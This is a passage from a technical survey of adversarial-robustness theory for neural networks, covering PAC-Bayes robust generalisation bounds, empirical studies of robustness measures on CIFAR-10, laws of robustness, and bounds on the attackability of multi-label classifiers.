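Changing a network's weights also changes which alteration of the input is worst. Under attack, the noisy network and the original then receive different inputs, so even a small difference in the weights might lead to a large difference in the scores.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) controlled this with an extra assumption. For the fast gradient method, an attack that takes one step along the gradient of the loss, they assumed that this gradient has length at least κ everywhere near the data. Their bound then grows with a quantity that Xiao and colleagues restate as

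$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\Big).$$

With ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, $C$ is about a million for the example network. If the loss is flat anywhere near the data, κ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem also covers only the attacks specified in it, and a stronger attack may do more damage.

Xiao and colleagues remove the assumption by comparing the smallest margin that each network has anywhere within the budget, rather than the scores on two different altered inputs. If two functions differ by at most Δ at every point of a region, their minima over that region also differ by at most Δ, even if they occur at different points. The noise bound for clean inputs therefore also holds for altered ones once $B$ is replaced with $B+\varepsilon$, the largest norm an altered input can have.

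Let $\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)$ be the share of training examples whose margin under the worst $\ell_2$ attack is at most γ. Their theorem for networks of width at most $h$ is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},$$
$$\Phi(f)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},$$

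where $c$ is a constant. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean bound that Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2017. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the theorem measures $B$ and ε in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and multiplies their sum by the square root of the number of features, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and don't explain why robust generalisation is worse in practice. This is convincing for terms like $C$, which the new proof removes. But the comparison of bounds doesn't identify the real cause, because two upper bounds can have the same form while the quantities they bound behave differently. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training produces weights with a larger Φ, but this needs evidence from trained networks.

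### Two million for an error rate

For the example network, with a margin of 1, a leading constant of 1 and a negligible budget, the second term of the theorem is

$$\frac{30\times10\times66\times1{,}024\times22.4}{1\times224}\ \approx\ 2{,}000{,}000.$$

The numerator is the product of the input norm, the number of layers, $\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}$, the ten spectral norms, and the square root of the summed stable ranks. The denominator is the margin times $\sqrt n$. This term is about two million, or roughly 260 million with the constants in the proof, so the bound is vacuous. Even without those constants, bringing the term down to 1 would take about $2\times10^{17}$ training examples. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 raises the term by only 1.7%, so the attack is not what makes the bound vacuous.

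The largest factor, 1,024, is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is also the layer-by-layer bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. With 20 layers it would be about a million. In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, each layer instead contributes a factor of $\|W_i\|_2+1$, and the product over ten layers is 59,049.

However, reducing the spectral norms to 1 would still leave a bound of about 2,000, and it would usually shrink the margins too. In fact, no choice of weights makes this bound informative for a network of this size. An input of norm $B+\varepsilon$ can produce a margin of at most $\sqrt2\,(B+\varepsilon)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$. If γ is larger than this, every training example counts as an error and the bound is at least 1. If γ is smaller, the second term is at least

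$$\frac{L\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2}}{\sqrt{2n}},$$

which no longer contains the product of spectral norms. It is 47 for the example network. Even if every layer had a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible value, it would be 6.6. Ten layers of width 512 would need more than two million training examples before any weights at all could give a bound below 1, even with a constant of 1. Small spectral norms therefore can't rescue the guarantee, although they may still make a network more robust.

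### Robust overfitting and the gap to explain

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it rose and fell with the real generalisation gap. Under attack, part of that gap comes from robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter highlighted in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). As adversarial training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but peaks and then falls on test images. In ordinary training, continuing for longer usually harms test accuracy much less. A common remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which uses a version of the network saved near the peak.

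Xiao and colleagues compared their bound with the measured gap on VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without attack, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Clean bound | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Gap under attack, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
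| Robust bound | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

All the bounds are vacuous, but they rank the three data sets correctly, and on each data set they are larger for adversarial training. This supports the suggestion that adversarial training increases Φ, but the bounds do not grow in proportion to the measured gaps. From MNIST to CIFAR-100, the ratio of the robust bound to the clean one rises from about 2 to 49, while the ratio of the measured gaps falls from about 9 to 3. The bounds can also misorder networks trained on different data sets. The MNIST network under attack has a slightly larger gap than the clean CIFAR-10 network, but its bound is about 40,000 times smaller.

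Six networks on data sets of obviously different difficulty are a weak test, because a designer usually has one data set and wants to know which training choices will narrow the gap.

### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested this on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They varied eight settings:

- the architecture: ResNet-18 or one of two larger residual networks
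- the training method: ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, which gives misclassified examples special treatment
- the number of attack steps during training: 1 or 10
- the optimiser: ordinary gradient descent, or a version that also perturbs the weights adversarially
- the batch size: 32, 64, 128 or 256
- data augmentation by cropping and flipping images: on or off
- extra training data: with or without
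- early stopping: with or without

The robust generalisation gap, measured with a ten-step projected gradient descent attack, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none withstood it on more than 65% of test images.

For each network, Kim and colleagues computed more than 20 measures on the training images and compared them with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation τ. τ is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.79 means the two rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, and a τ of zero means they agree on half, as expected by chance.

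The table gives τ for selected measures. The middle column includes only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images is at most 1.5, which excludes networks that fit those images badly. Kim and colleagues computed the measures marked "attacked" on attacked training images.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, networks that fit | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
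| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Average probability margin, attacked | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
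| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Weight-noise measure, attacked | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |

Kim and colleagues found no strong correlation between the product of spectral norms, which dominates the PAC-Bayes bound, and the gap under any condition they examined. For networks with the same architecture, τ averaged 0.03. This is evidence against spectral complexity explaining the gap, but it isn't decisive, because they tested the product alone and the bound also includes the margin and stable ranks. The product of Frobenius norms correlated more strongly with the gap when the architecture was fixed, with a τ of 0.37. Mixing architectures hides this relationship, because the logarithm of the product is between about 50 and 100 for ResNet-18 but between 140 and 200 for one of the larger networks.

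The path norm tracked the gap best. It is computed by squaring all the weights, feeding in an input of ones and adding up the outputs. Among networks that fit their attacked training images, its logarithm rose almost linearly with the gap. The path norm depends on how the layers connect, whereas the product of spectral norms is how much the network would stretch an input if every layer stretched the same direction as much as it could.

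**Margins.** The strongest correlation seems to be the opposite of what the bounds suggest. Larger margins reduce the generalisation term in the bounds, but networks with larger margins on attacked training images had wider generalisation gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation.

The correlation alone doesn't show harm, because fitting the training images better widens the gap unless test accuracy rises by as much. Networks with larger margins also tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images (τ = 0.60). Better evidence for the conclusion is that test robustness was highest when the average cross-entropy on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than at its lowest. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, which depend on the ratio of weight norms to margins, not on the margins alone.

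**Smoothness.** Smoother networks had wider gaps on average, whether Kim and colleagues measured smoothness by the change in output under attack or by the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest change in output near the training images. One reason is that a network with no robustness fails on training and test images alike, so its gap is close to zero. The local Lipschitz constant's correlation with the gap vanishes among networks that fit their attacked training images. The constant's correlation with test robust accuracy is −0.40, so the smoother of two networks was the more robust in about 70% of pairs. This supports the Lipschitz inequality as a guide to robustness.

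The evidence for boundary thickness, an extension of the margin that uses adversarial examples, depends on which networks a study includes. An earlier study, which compared only networks from standard adversarial training, proposed that thicker boundaries go with narrower gaps. Kim and colleagues confirmed the relationship for such networks, but it disappeared when they included other training methods.

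**Flatness.** Many researchers expect a network to generalise better if small changes to its weights barely affect the loss, which is also the intuition behind PAC-Bayes bounds. Most flatness measures had correlations near zero or of the wrong sign. Among networks trained without early stopping that fit their training images, those with sharper minima had narrower gaps. The exception among the measures was one based on how much weight noise a network tolerates, with a τ of 0.59. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the measure separating robust from non-robust networks. Among networks that fit their training images, its τ fell to 0.26.

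**Gradients.** The size of the loss gradient with respect to the input was the most reliable measure when Kim and colleagues grouped networks with nearly equal cross-entropy on attacked training images, with a τ of −0.35. Larger gradients went with narrower gaps, which is again the reverse of what one might expect, since several training methods penalise large gradients to improve robustness. Larger gradients did not go with higher test robustness, so this result is no reason for a designer to increase them.

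No measure was reliable under all conditions. When Kim and colleagues varied one setting and held the other seven fixed, the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, often had a standard deviation above 0.5.

They then checked more than 100 published networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The margin and input-gradient results also held for these networks, but the norms performed poorly. Over all the CIFAR-10 networks, τ was 0.02 for the path norm and 0.10 for the product of Frobenius norms. Comparing only networks with the same architecture raised the path norm's τ to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. These networks also differ in their activation functions and training data, which may change the scale of the norms without changing robustness.

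The main experiment used residual networks, one data set and one type of attack. Stronger attacks such as AutoAttack would lower some of the measured accuracies and might change the rankings. The correlations also don't show what would happen if a designer changed a measure directly, for instance by adding a penalty on it to the training loss.

### Refinements since 2023

Later work has not settled which measure to use. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still calls finding a reliable measure of robust generalisation challenging, and cites the negative correlations Kim and colleagues found.

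*Position* (2025), a paper on ordinary generalisation, argues that many existing measures are fragile. It reasons that modest changes in a network's size, optimiser or stopping time have little effect on its clean test accuracy, so they should also have little effect on a measure that captures the causes of generalisation. One relatively simple bound, based on the functions a network can represent rather than on its weights, was stable in this way. However, it is insensitive to the training procedure, so it cannot show how training affects generalisation.

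That limitation matters more under attack, because robust accuracy can depend strongly on when training stops. A useful measure of robust generalisation should therefore change during robust overfitting. This makes stability under small changes to the training procedure, at least to the stopping time, a doubtful criterion for robust bounds.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) refines the theorem of Xiao and colleagues. Earlier PAC-Bayes proofs use independent noise for each weight. Jin and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated, so their bound depends on the correlation matrix of the weights as well as on the budget. This suggests penalising strong correlations during adversarial training. They estimate the correlations from each layer's activations, and report that the penalty improves robustness on its own and with other training methods, for several architectures and data sets.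 These experiments support the penalty as a training method, but they don't show that the bound is close to the true risk.

This approach seems unlikely to give a non-vacuous bound for a standard network. Jin and colleagues describe their robust bound as being as tight as the clean one, but the clean bound was already above a billion for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained VGG-19, the robust bound would have to shrink by a factor of more than $6\times10^{10}$ to be informative. Xiao and colleagues called the excessive size of norm-based bounds an open problem, with or without an attack.

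Mustafa and colleagues published a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on risk under attack in 2023. It applies to stochastic networks, whose weights are random, so it avoids the step from noisy weights to fixed ones. For the example network, that step reduces the permitted noise to two billionths. A designer who wants this kind of guarantee may therefore have to deploy the randomised network instead of the usual one with fixed weights.

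## Networks that fit noisy data: how size limits smoothness

The upper bounds from weight norms are small only when a network is smooth relative to its margins, and a network's size limits how smooth it can be. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that a model that fits noisy labels closely has a large Lipschitz constant unless it has far more parameters than training examples. This does not imply a lower bound on adversarial risk, because a Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, while an attacker needs a steep slope near the inputs that occur in practice.

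### The law of robustness

Suppose labels lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is the squared error. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, which is the error of the best possible predictor. A model whose average squared error on $n$ training examples is at most σ² − θ, for some θ > 0, has fitted part of the noise. If the model has $p$ parameters and the inputs have $d$ features, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant Λ satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

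$$\Lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\theta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Solving $n$ equations usually takes about $n$ unknowns, so $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the labels. With $n$ parameters, the bound on Λ is of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping Λ constant as $d$ grows takes about $nd$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke show that $nd$ parameters can also be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training input, with the label as its height. Storing the positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. But not every model of that size is smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which stay non-robust no matter how many parameters they have.

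The law has three main assumptions:

- **Label noise.** Without noise, the true labelling rule might itself be smooth, and a small model could fit it exactly. Training that stops at the noise level also avoids the law, which may be one reason why early stopping helps against robust overfitting.
- **Isoperimetry.** This is a form of concentration of measure. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant Λ, the probability that its value differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2c\Lambda^2)}$, for a constant $c$. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ per feature satisfy this, as do uniform inputs on the unit sphere. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
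- **Bounded parameters.** Their size may grow only polynomially with $n$ and $d$. Otherwise a single real number could index a list of approximations to all Lipschitz functions, and counting parameters would mean nothing.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without the last assumption, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Peter weakens the isoperimetry assumption to allow heavier tails, but only for models with at most about $61n$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is far below $nd$ for images.

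### Why small, smooth models cannot fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are fair coin tosses, +1 or −1. The mean of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant Λ is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry the function outputs that label with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2c\Lambda^2)}$. About half the examples have that label, and the function must output it on all of them to fit the sample. Ignoring constants, the probability that it fits the whole sample is at most $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$.

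For a class of $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most

$$N e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}=\exp\!\Big(\ln N-\frac{nd}{\Lambda^2}\Big),$$

which is tiny unless Λ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$. Rounding each of $p$ bounded parameters to a fine grid turns an infinite class into a finite one, with $\ln N$ equal to $p$ times a logarithm. For a network with $L$ layers this logarithm can grow in proportion to $L$, which weakens the bound by a factor of $\sqrt L$.

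When a model fits the data only partially, Bubeck and Sellke use the noise $z_i=y_i-\mathbb E[y\mid x_i]$. Except on rare samples, the model's training error can be θ below the noise level only if the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ is at least θ/4. Isoperimetry makes such a large average unlikely for any fixed smooth function.

The same count shows why compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law. If only $s$ of the $p$ parameters are non-zero, $\ln N$ is about $s\ln p$, so the size of the original network affects $\ln N$ only logarithmically.

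### MNIST, ImageNet and effective dimension

Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke therefore assume that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of $d$. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$, without constants, for a network with 200,000 parameters for MNIST and one with a billion for ImageNet.

| Data set | Dimension used | $nd$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
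| MNIST, 60,000 images | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million | 15 |
| MNIST | 150 | 9 million | 6.7 |
| MNIST | 15 | 0.9 million | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, 14 million images | 200,000 (all values) | 2.8 trillion | 53 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 28 billion | 5.3 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 0.56 billion | 0.75 |

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke use effective dimensions from 15 to 150 and predict that a smooth fit takes between 1 million and 10 million parameters. They compare this with 2018 experiments by Madry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The prediction is closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, because the experiments measured robust test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the law concerns training error and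 slopes in $\ell_2$.

For ImageNet, "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values in each image. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, so the paper suggests that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

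This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, and with that value networks of the time were already large enough. Such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data on a sphere of radius $r<1$ behaves as if its dimension were $d/r^2$. But raising 40 to 2,000 would require a radius of about 0.14, and they report no measurement of the radius.

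Peter's version has a factor of θ/512, and θ cannot exceed 1. For Gaussian-like data and any model with at least as many parameters as examples, the lower bound on Λ is therefore below $\sqrt d/512$, which is 0.055 for MNIST's 784 pixels and 0.87 for ImageNet's 200,000 values. Both bounds are vacuous, because any function that outputs +1 at one point of the unit ball and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Peter did not optimise the constants, and a better proof may improve them. For now, the law describes how the required size scales with $n$ and $d$, but it does not show that a particular image network is steep.

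### Bounded data of any shape

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in the unit ball. They prove two lower bounds on Λ, of order

$$\theta\sqrt{\frac np}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta\,n^{1/d}.$$

The first bound lacks the factor $\sqrt d$ because it must also hold for data on a line, where extra dimensions do not help separate the points. Wu and colleagues present it as confirming an earlier conjecture for two-layer networks with polynomially bounded weights. However, Shmalo states the conjecture as $\sqrt{n/m}$ for a network with $m$ neurons. Such a network has $p \approx md$ weights, so the conjectured value is $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is larger than their bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

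The second bound holds for models of any size. Among $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional ball, some must lie within a constant times $n^{-1/d}$ of each other, so fitting different labels on close neighbours requires a slope of about $n^{1/d}$. Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data, because enough noisy examples make a smooth fit impossible.

For images, the curse is negligible because $n^{1/d}$ is close to 1. If every pixel counts as a dimension, it is 1.014 for MNIST and 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Doubling $n^{1/d}$ in 784 dimensions would require about $10^{236}$ times as many examples. The theorem also divides $n^{1/d}$ by at least 96 and multiplies θ by 1/8, so the strongest bound it can give for MNIST is Λ > 0.0013. With an effective dimension of 10, $n^{1/d}$ would be 3, but the bound would still be below 0.01.

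### From fitting noise to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study this for the squared loss. An attack with budget ε changes a model's output by at most Λε, which limits the empirical adversarial risk. The true adversarial risk is at least σ². For a model that beats the noise level by θ, the robust generalisation gap is therefore at least

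$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\theta}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

If σ² is 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and Λε is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. Once Λε reaches 0.2, the bound gives no information.

Rademacher complexity bounds the gap from above. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant Λ, the complexity of the worst-case losses is of order $\Lambda n^{-1/d}$. More and colleagues conclude that Λ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, as in the bound without an attack.

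They then consider only functions whose squared adversarial loss averages at most $r$, to get closer to the models that training finds. The resulting bound on Λ depends on ε and $\sqrt{r/n}$, and they conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes for low-error functions. For a fixed budget, though, the new bound levels off as $n$ grows, at

$$\frac{\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\theta}}{\varepsilon},$$

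which is 2 in the example above if ε is 0.1. The bound of Wu and colleagues covers the same functions and keeps growing with $n$. The change of order therefore comes from the proof and does not show that low-error functions can be smoother.

The link to robust generalisation remains incomplete. More and colleagues show that a smooth model that fits noise has a robust generalisation gap, but not that the gap is smaller for larger or smoother networks. Their bounds do not include the number of parameters, and they have not extended the bounds to the usual classification losses or tested them on trained networks.

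### When every accurate predictor is steep

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, relates adversarial risk to how much an attack changes the output on typical inputs. For the 0-1 loss, every classifier satisfies

$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ B_\varepsilon(f),$$

where $B_\varepsilon(f)$ is again the probability that an attack can change the prediction. If the prediction changes, the old and new answers cannot both match the label, so the classifier errs on the original input or on the altered one. A classifier with a clean risk of 5% whose answer an attacker can change on 45% of inputs has an adversarial risk of at least 40%.

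For regression with loss $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the corresponding bound is

$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac16\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x')-f(x)|^2\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is large for every predictor with near-optimal clean risk, robustness requires giving up some accuracy. The trade-off holds even when the learner knows the distribution, so more data cannot remove it.

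In linear regression, accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise with standard deviation σ, where the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. An $\ell_2$ attack of size ε can move the prediction by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the conflict arises once ε is well above $\sigma/\|w\|_2$. With σ = 1 and $\|w\|_2=10$, this threshold is 0.1.

Bahmani states that the threshold for $\ell_\infty$ attacks falls like $1/\sqrt d$, which is true for evenly spread weights but not in general. His formula contains the maximum of $\|w\|_2^2/\|w\|_1^2$, which he gives as $1/d$. That is the minimum; the maximum is 1, which occurs when $w$ has a single non-zero entry.

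Bahmani also derives a condition on the data. A useful predictor has to vary with the label, and the question is whether it can do so without being steep near typical inputs. He defines a constant $C(\varepsilon)$ as the largest ratio, over the available predictors, between how much the output varies across the distribution and how much an attack changes it on average. If some predictor has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best clean risk $R_\star$, then, up to constants,

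$$C(\varepsilon)+2\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{R_\star}.$$

For small $\ell_2$ budgets, $C(\varepsilon)$ behaves like $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the Poincaré constant of the distribution, which is the largest ratio of a function's variance to its mean squared gradient. For a standard Gaussian this constant is 1, and in the linear example the condition again gives a threshold of order 0.1. For well-separated clusters the constant is very large, because a function can stay flat on each cluster and change in the empty space between them. The condition therefore allows accurate and robust classifiers on separated image classes, but it doesn't guarantee that they exist or that a learner can find them.

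### Steep slopes far from typical inputs

A large global Lipschitz constant Λ allows adversarial examples but doesn't guarantee that typical inputs have any nearby. For example, if 1,200 of 60,000 training labels are wrong, a smooth score on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions can fit them with a spike of radius 0.001 at each mislabelled example, which raises Λ to about 2,000. Yet fewer than one new input in $10^{240}$ lies within 0.5 of any spike, so the spikes add practically nothing to the adversarial risk at budgets below 0.49.

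Bubeck and Sellke likewise note that a function can fit the noise while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so their law has to use the steepest slope. Bahmani's bound, by contrast, depends on changes in the score near the data, which are nearly the same for the spiked score as for the original.

A small Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness. A model with a bump at each training input has a small Lipschitz constant Λ, but a new input on the unit sphere is typically about 1.41 from every training input. The model outputs zero there, so it has no margin and does no better than guessing.

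von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary, which doesn't change when a designer rescales the scores. For a finite class of $N$ classifiers on isoperimetric data, let $p=\ln N$ be at least $n$. If a classifier's training error is θ below the lowest true risk in the class, then in high dimension $S$ is at most of order

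$$\frac1\theta\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} .$$

By Markov's inequality, at most a share $S/\varepsilon$ of inputs can be further than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so $B_\varepsilon(f)\ge1-S/\varepsilon$. If $S$ is 0.05 and the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an attacker can change at least half of the predictions. With a clean risk of 2%, Bahmani's inequality then gives an adversarial risk of at least 48%.

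On a single isoperimetric distribution, however, concentration of measure already limits $S$ to about $3.3\sqrt{c/d}$ for any classifier that splits the inputs evenly, whatever its size and even if it fits no noise. The new law's bound is at least of order $\sqrt{c/d}$ whenever $p\ge n$, so up to constants it adds nothing in this case. The law can add something for mixtures with separated classes, to which von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends.

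In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, $S$ rose with network width and tracked test accuracy, while norm-based measures were largely uninformative. Kim and colleagues' results from 1,344 networks also support local measures. The steepest slope near training images tracked robust test accuracy better than the product of spectral norms, which bounds the slope everywhere.

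## Multi-label and categorical classifiers: bounds used to explain attackability

Many classifiers assign each input several labels instead of a single class. For example, a security product may label a stalkware app, which lets someone spy on a phone's owner, as recording calls, reading files and tracking location. The app's author may want to avoid the first two labels but keep the third, so the app passes as parental control software. Because an attack can change one label or several, a theory of vulnerability has to measure how much damage the attack can do.

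### Counting the labels an attack can flip

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, measure the damage by counting labels. Suppose there are $m$ labels, each with a true value $y_j=\pm1$ and a score $h_j(x)$ whose sign is the classifier's answer. The attackability of the classifier at $x$ is the largest number of labels that one alteration within the budget can make wrong:

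$$A_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \#\{\,j:\ y_jh_j(x+r)\le0\,\}.$$

Attackability also includes labels that are wrong without an attack, so its average over inputs is the adversarial risk for a loss that counts wrong labels.

The attacker must use the same alteration $r$ for every label. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0. Label A flips at 1 or above, and labels B and C flip at −1.2 or below. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can flip any one of the three labels, but the attackability is 2 because no single alteration flips A together with B or C. With 20 labels, there are about a million possible sets of labels. Yang and colleagues note that finding the largest set that a single alteration can flip is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

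### The bound for linear classifiers

A linear multi-label classifier computes its scores for an input $x$ as $xW$, where each column of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for one label. The rank $k$ of $W$ is the number of linearly independent columns. If a stalkware classifier has 16 labels and rank 5, all 16 scores are linear combinations of the same five weighted sums of the input's features.

Yang and colleagues use the loss $\|y-xW\|_2$, the distance between the true labels and the scores. For inputs of norm at most $B$ and weights of spectral norm at most Λ, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

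$$R_\varepsilon(h)\le\hat R(h)+C\varepsilon+96\sqrt{\frac{B\Lambda k(1+B\Lambda)}{n}}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,C(m+2B)}{\sqrt n}+(m+B\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ is the larger of $\|W\|_2$ and 1.

The clean loss $\hat R(h)$ and the attack term $C\varepsilon$ come from the Lipschitz inequality, with $\|W\|_2$ as the Lipschitz constant of the scores. The other three terms make up the generalisation term and shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The first, which has the factor 96, grows with the rank. The second comes from the transport-map reduction of Tu and colleagues and grows with the diameter of the space of labelled examples. The third depends on the confidence level. The reduction also lets labels move, so $C$ can't fall below 1.

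With 10,000 examples, ten labels, rank 5, unit norms for inputs and weights, and 95% confidence, the three deviation terms are

$$3.04+2.55+0.13\approx5.7 .$$

The label vector has length $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ and the scores have length at most 1, so the clean loss of every such classifier lies between about 2.2 and 4.2. An attack can add at most ε to this loss, which gives a trivial bound of about 4.2 + ε on adversarial risk. The theorem's bound is at least 7.9 + ε, so it is vacuous at every attack budget ε. Even for the best possible classifier, the theorem improves on the trivial bound only with more than 80,000 examples.

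One of the data sets in the experiments has 966 apps and 16 labels, and half the apps are used for training. With unit norms, the diameter term alone is about 17, which is also well above the largest possible clean loss of 5.

### A gap in the proof, and a tighter bound

The proof takes its dependence on rank from a lemma about a single matrix. A matrix of rank $k$ maps a ball of inputs to a $k$-dimensional set of outputs, so the covering number of that set grows with exponent $k$. But the theorem requires a covering number for the whole class of matrices, which the lemma doesn't provide, because a matrix of rank $k$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns has $k(d+m-k)$ free parameters.

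A different argument still gives a bound with the rank in it. A standard contraction inequality bounds the Rademacher complexity of the loss by $\sqrt2$ times that of the scores, with a separate coin toss for each label. The complexity of the scores is at most $\|W\|_FB\sqrt{m/n}$, and the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is at most $\sqrt k\,\|W\|_2$. The complexity therefore adds at most

$$2\sqrt2\,B\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{km}{n}}$$

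to the clean bound, and the Lipschitz inequality adds Λε for the attack. In the worked example the complexity term is 0.2 and the confidence term about 0.02, so the adversarial loss is at most the clean sample loss plus 0.22 plus ε. The original bound was vacuous because of its proof, not because these classifiers generalise badly. Comparing the two also shows that the original statement is correct for up to about 1,150 labels, despite the gap.

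A tight bound on this loss would still give little information about attackability. Each wrong label adds at least 1 to the squared loss, so the number of wrong labels on an input is at most the squared loss. In the worked example the loss is never below 2.16, which is about 4.7 when squared, so even a perfect bound could not rule out four wrong labels out of ten.

### The bound for neural networks

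For a network with $L$ layers, Yang and colleagues replace $\|W\|_2$ in the attack term by the product of the layers' spectral norms and the Lipschitz constants of their activation functions. The rank term becomes

$$\frac{96\sqrt{mL\Lambda_L}}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{L}k_i\sqrt{d_i\Lambda_iC_i},$$

where layer $i$ has width $d_i$, rank $k_i$ and spectral norm at most $\Lambda_i$, and $C_i$ is a product of norms from other layers. The ranks now enter directly instead of through a square root. For networks of ordinary size this bound is vacuous, like the other norm-based bounds. The proof uses the same lemma about rank, and it assumes bounded activations such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU.

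### Why a term in an upper bound need not be a cause

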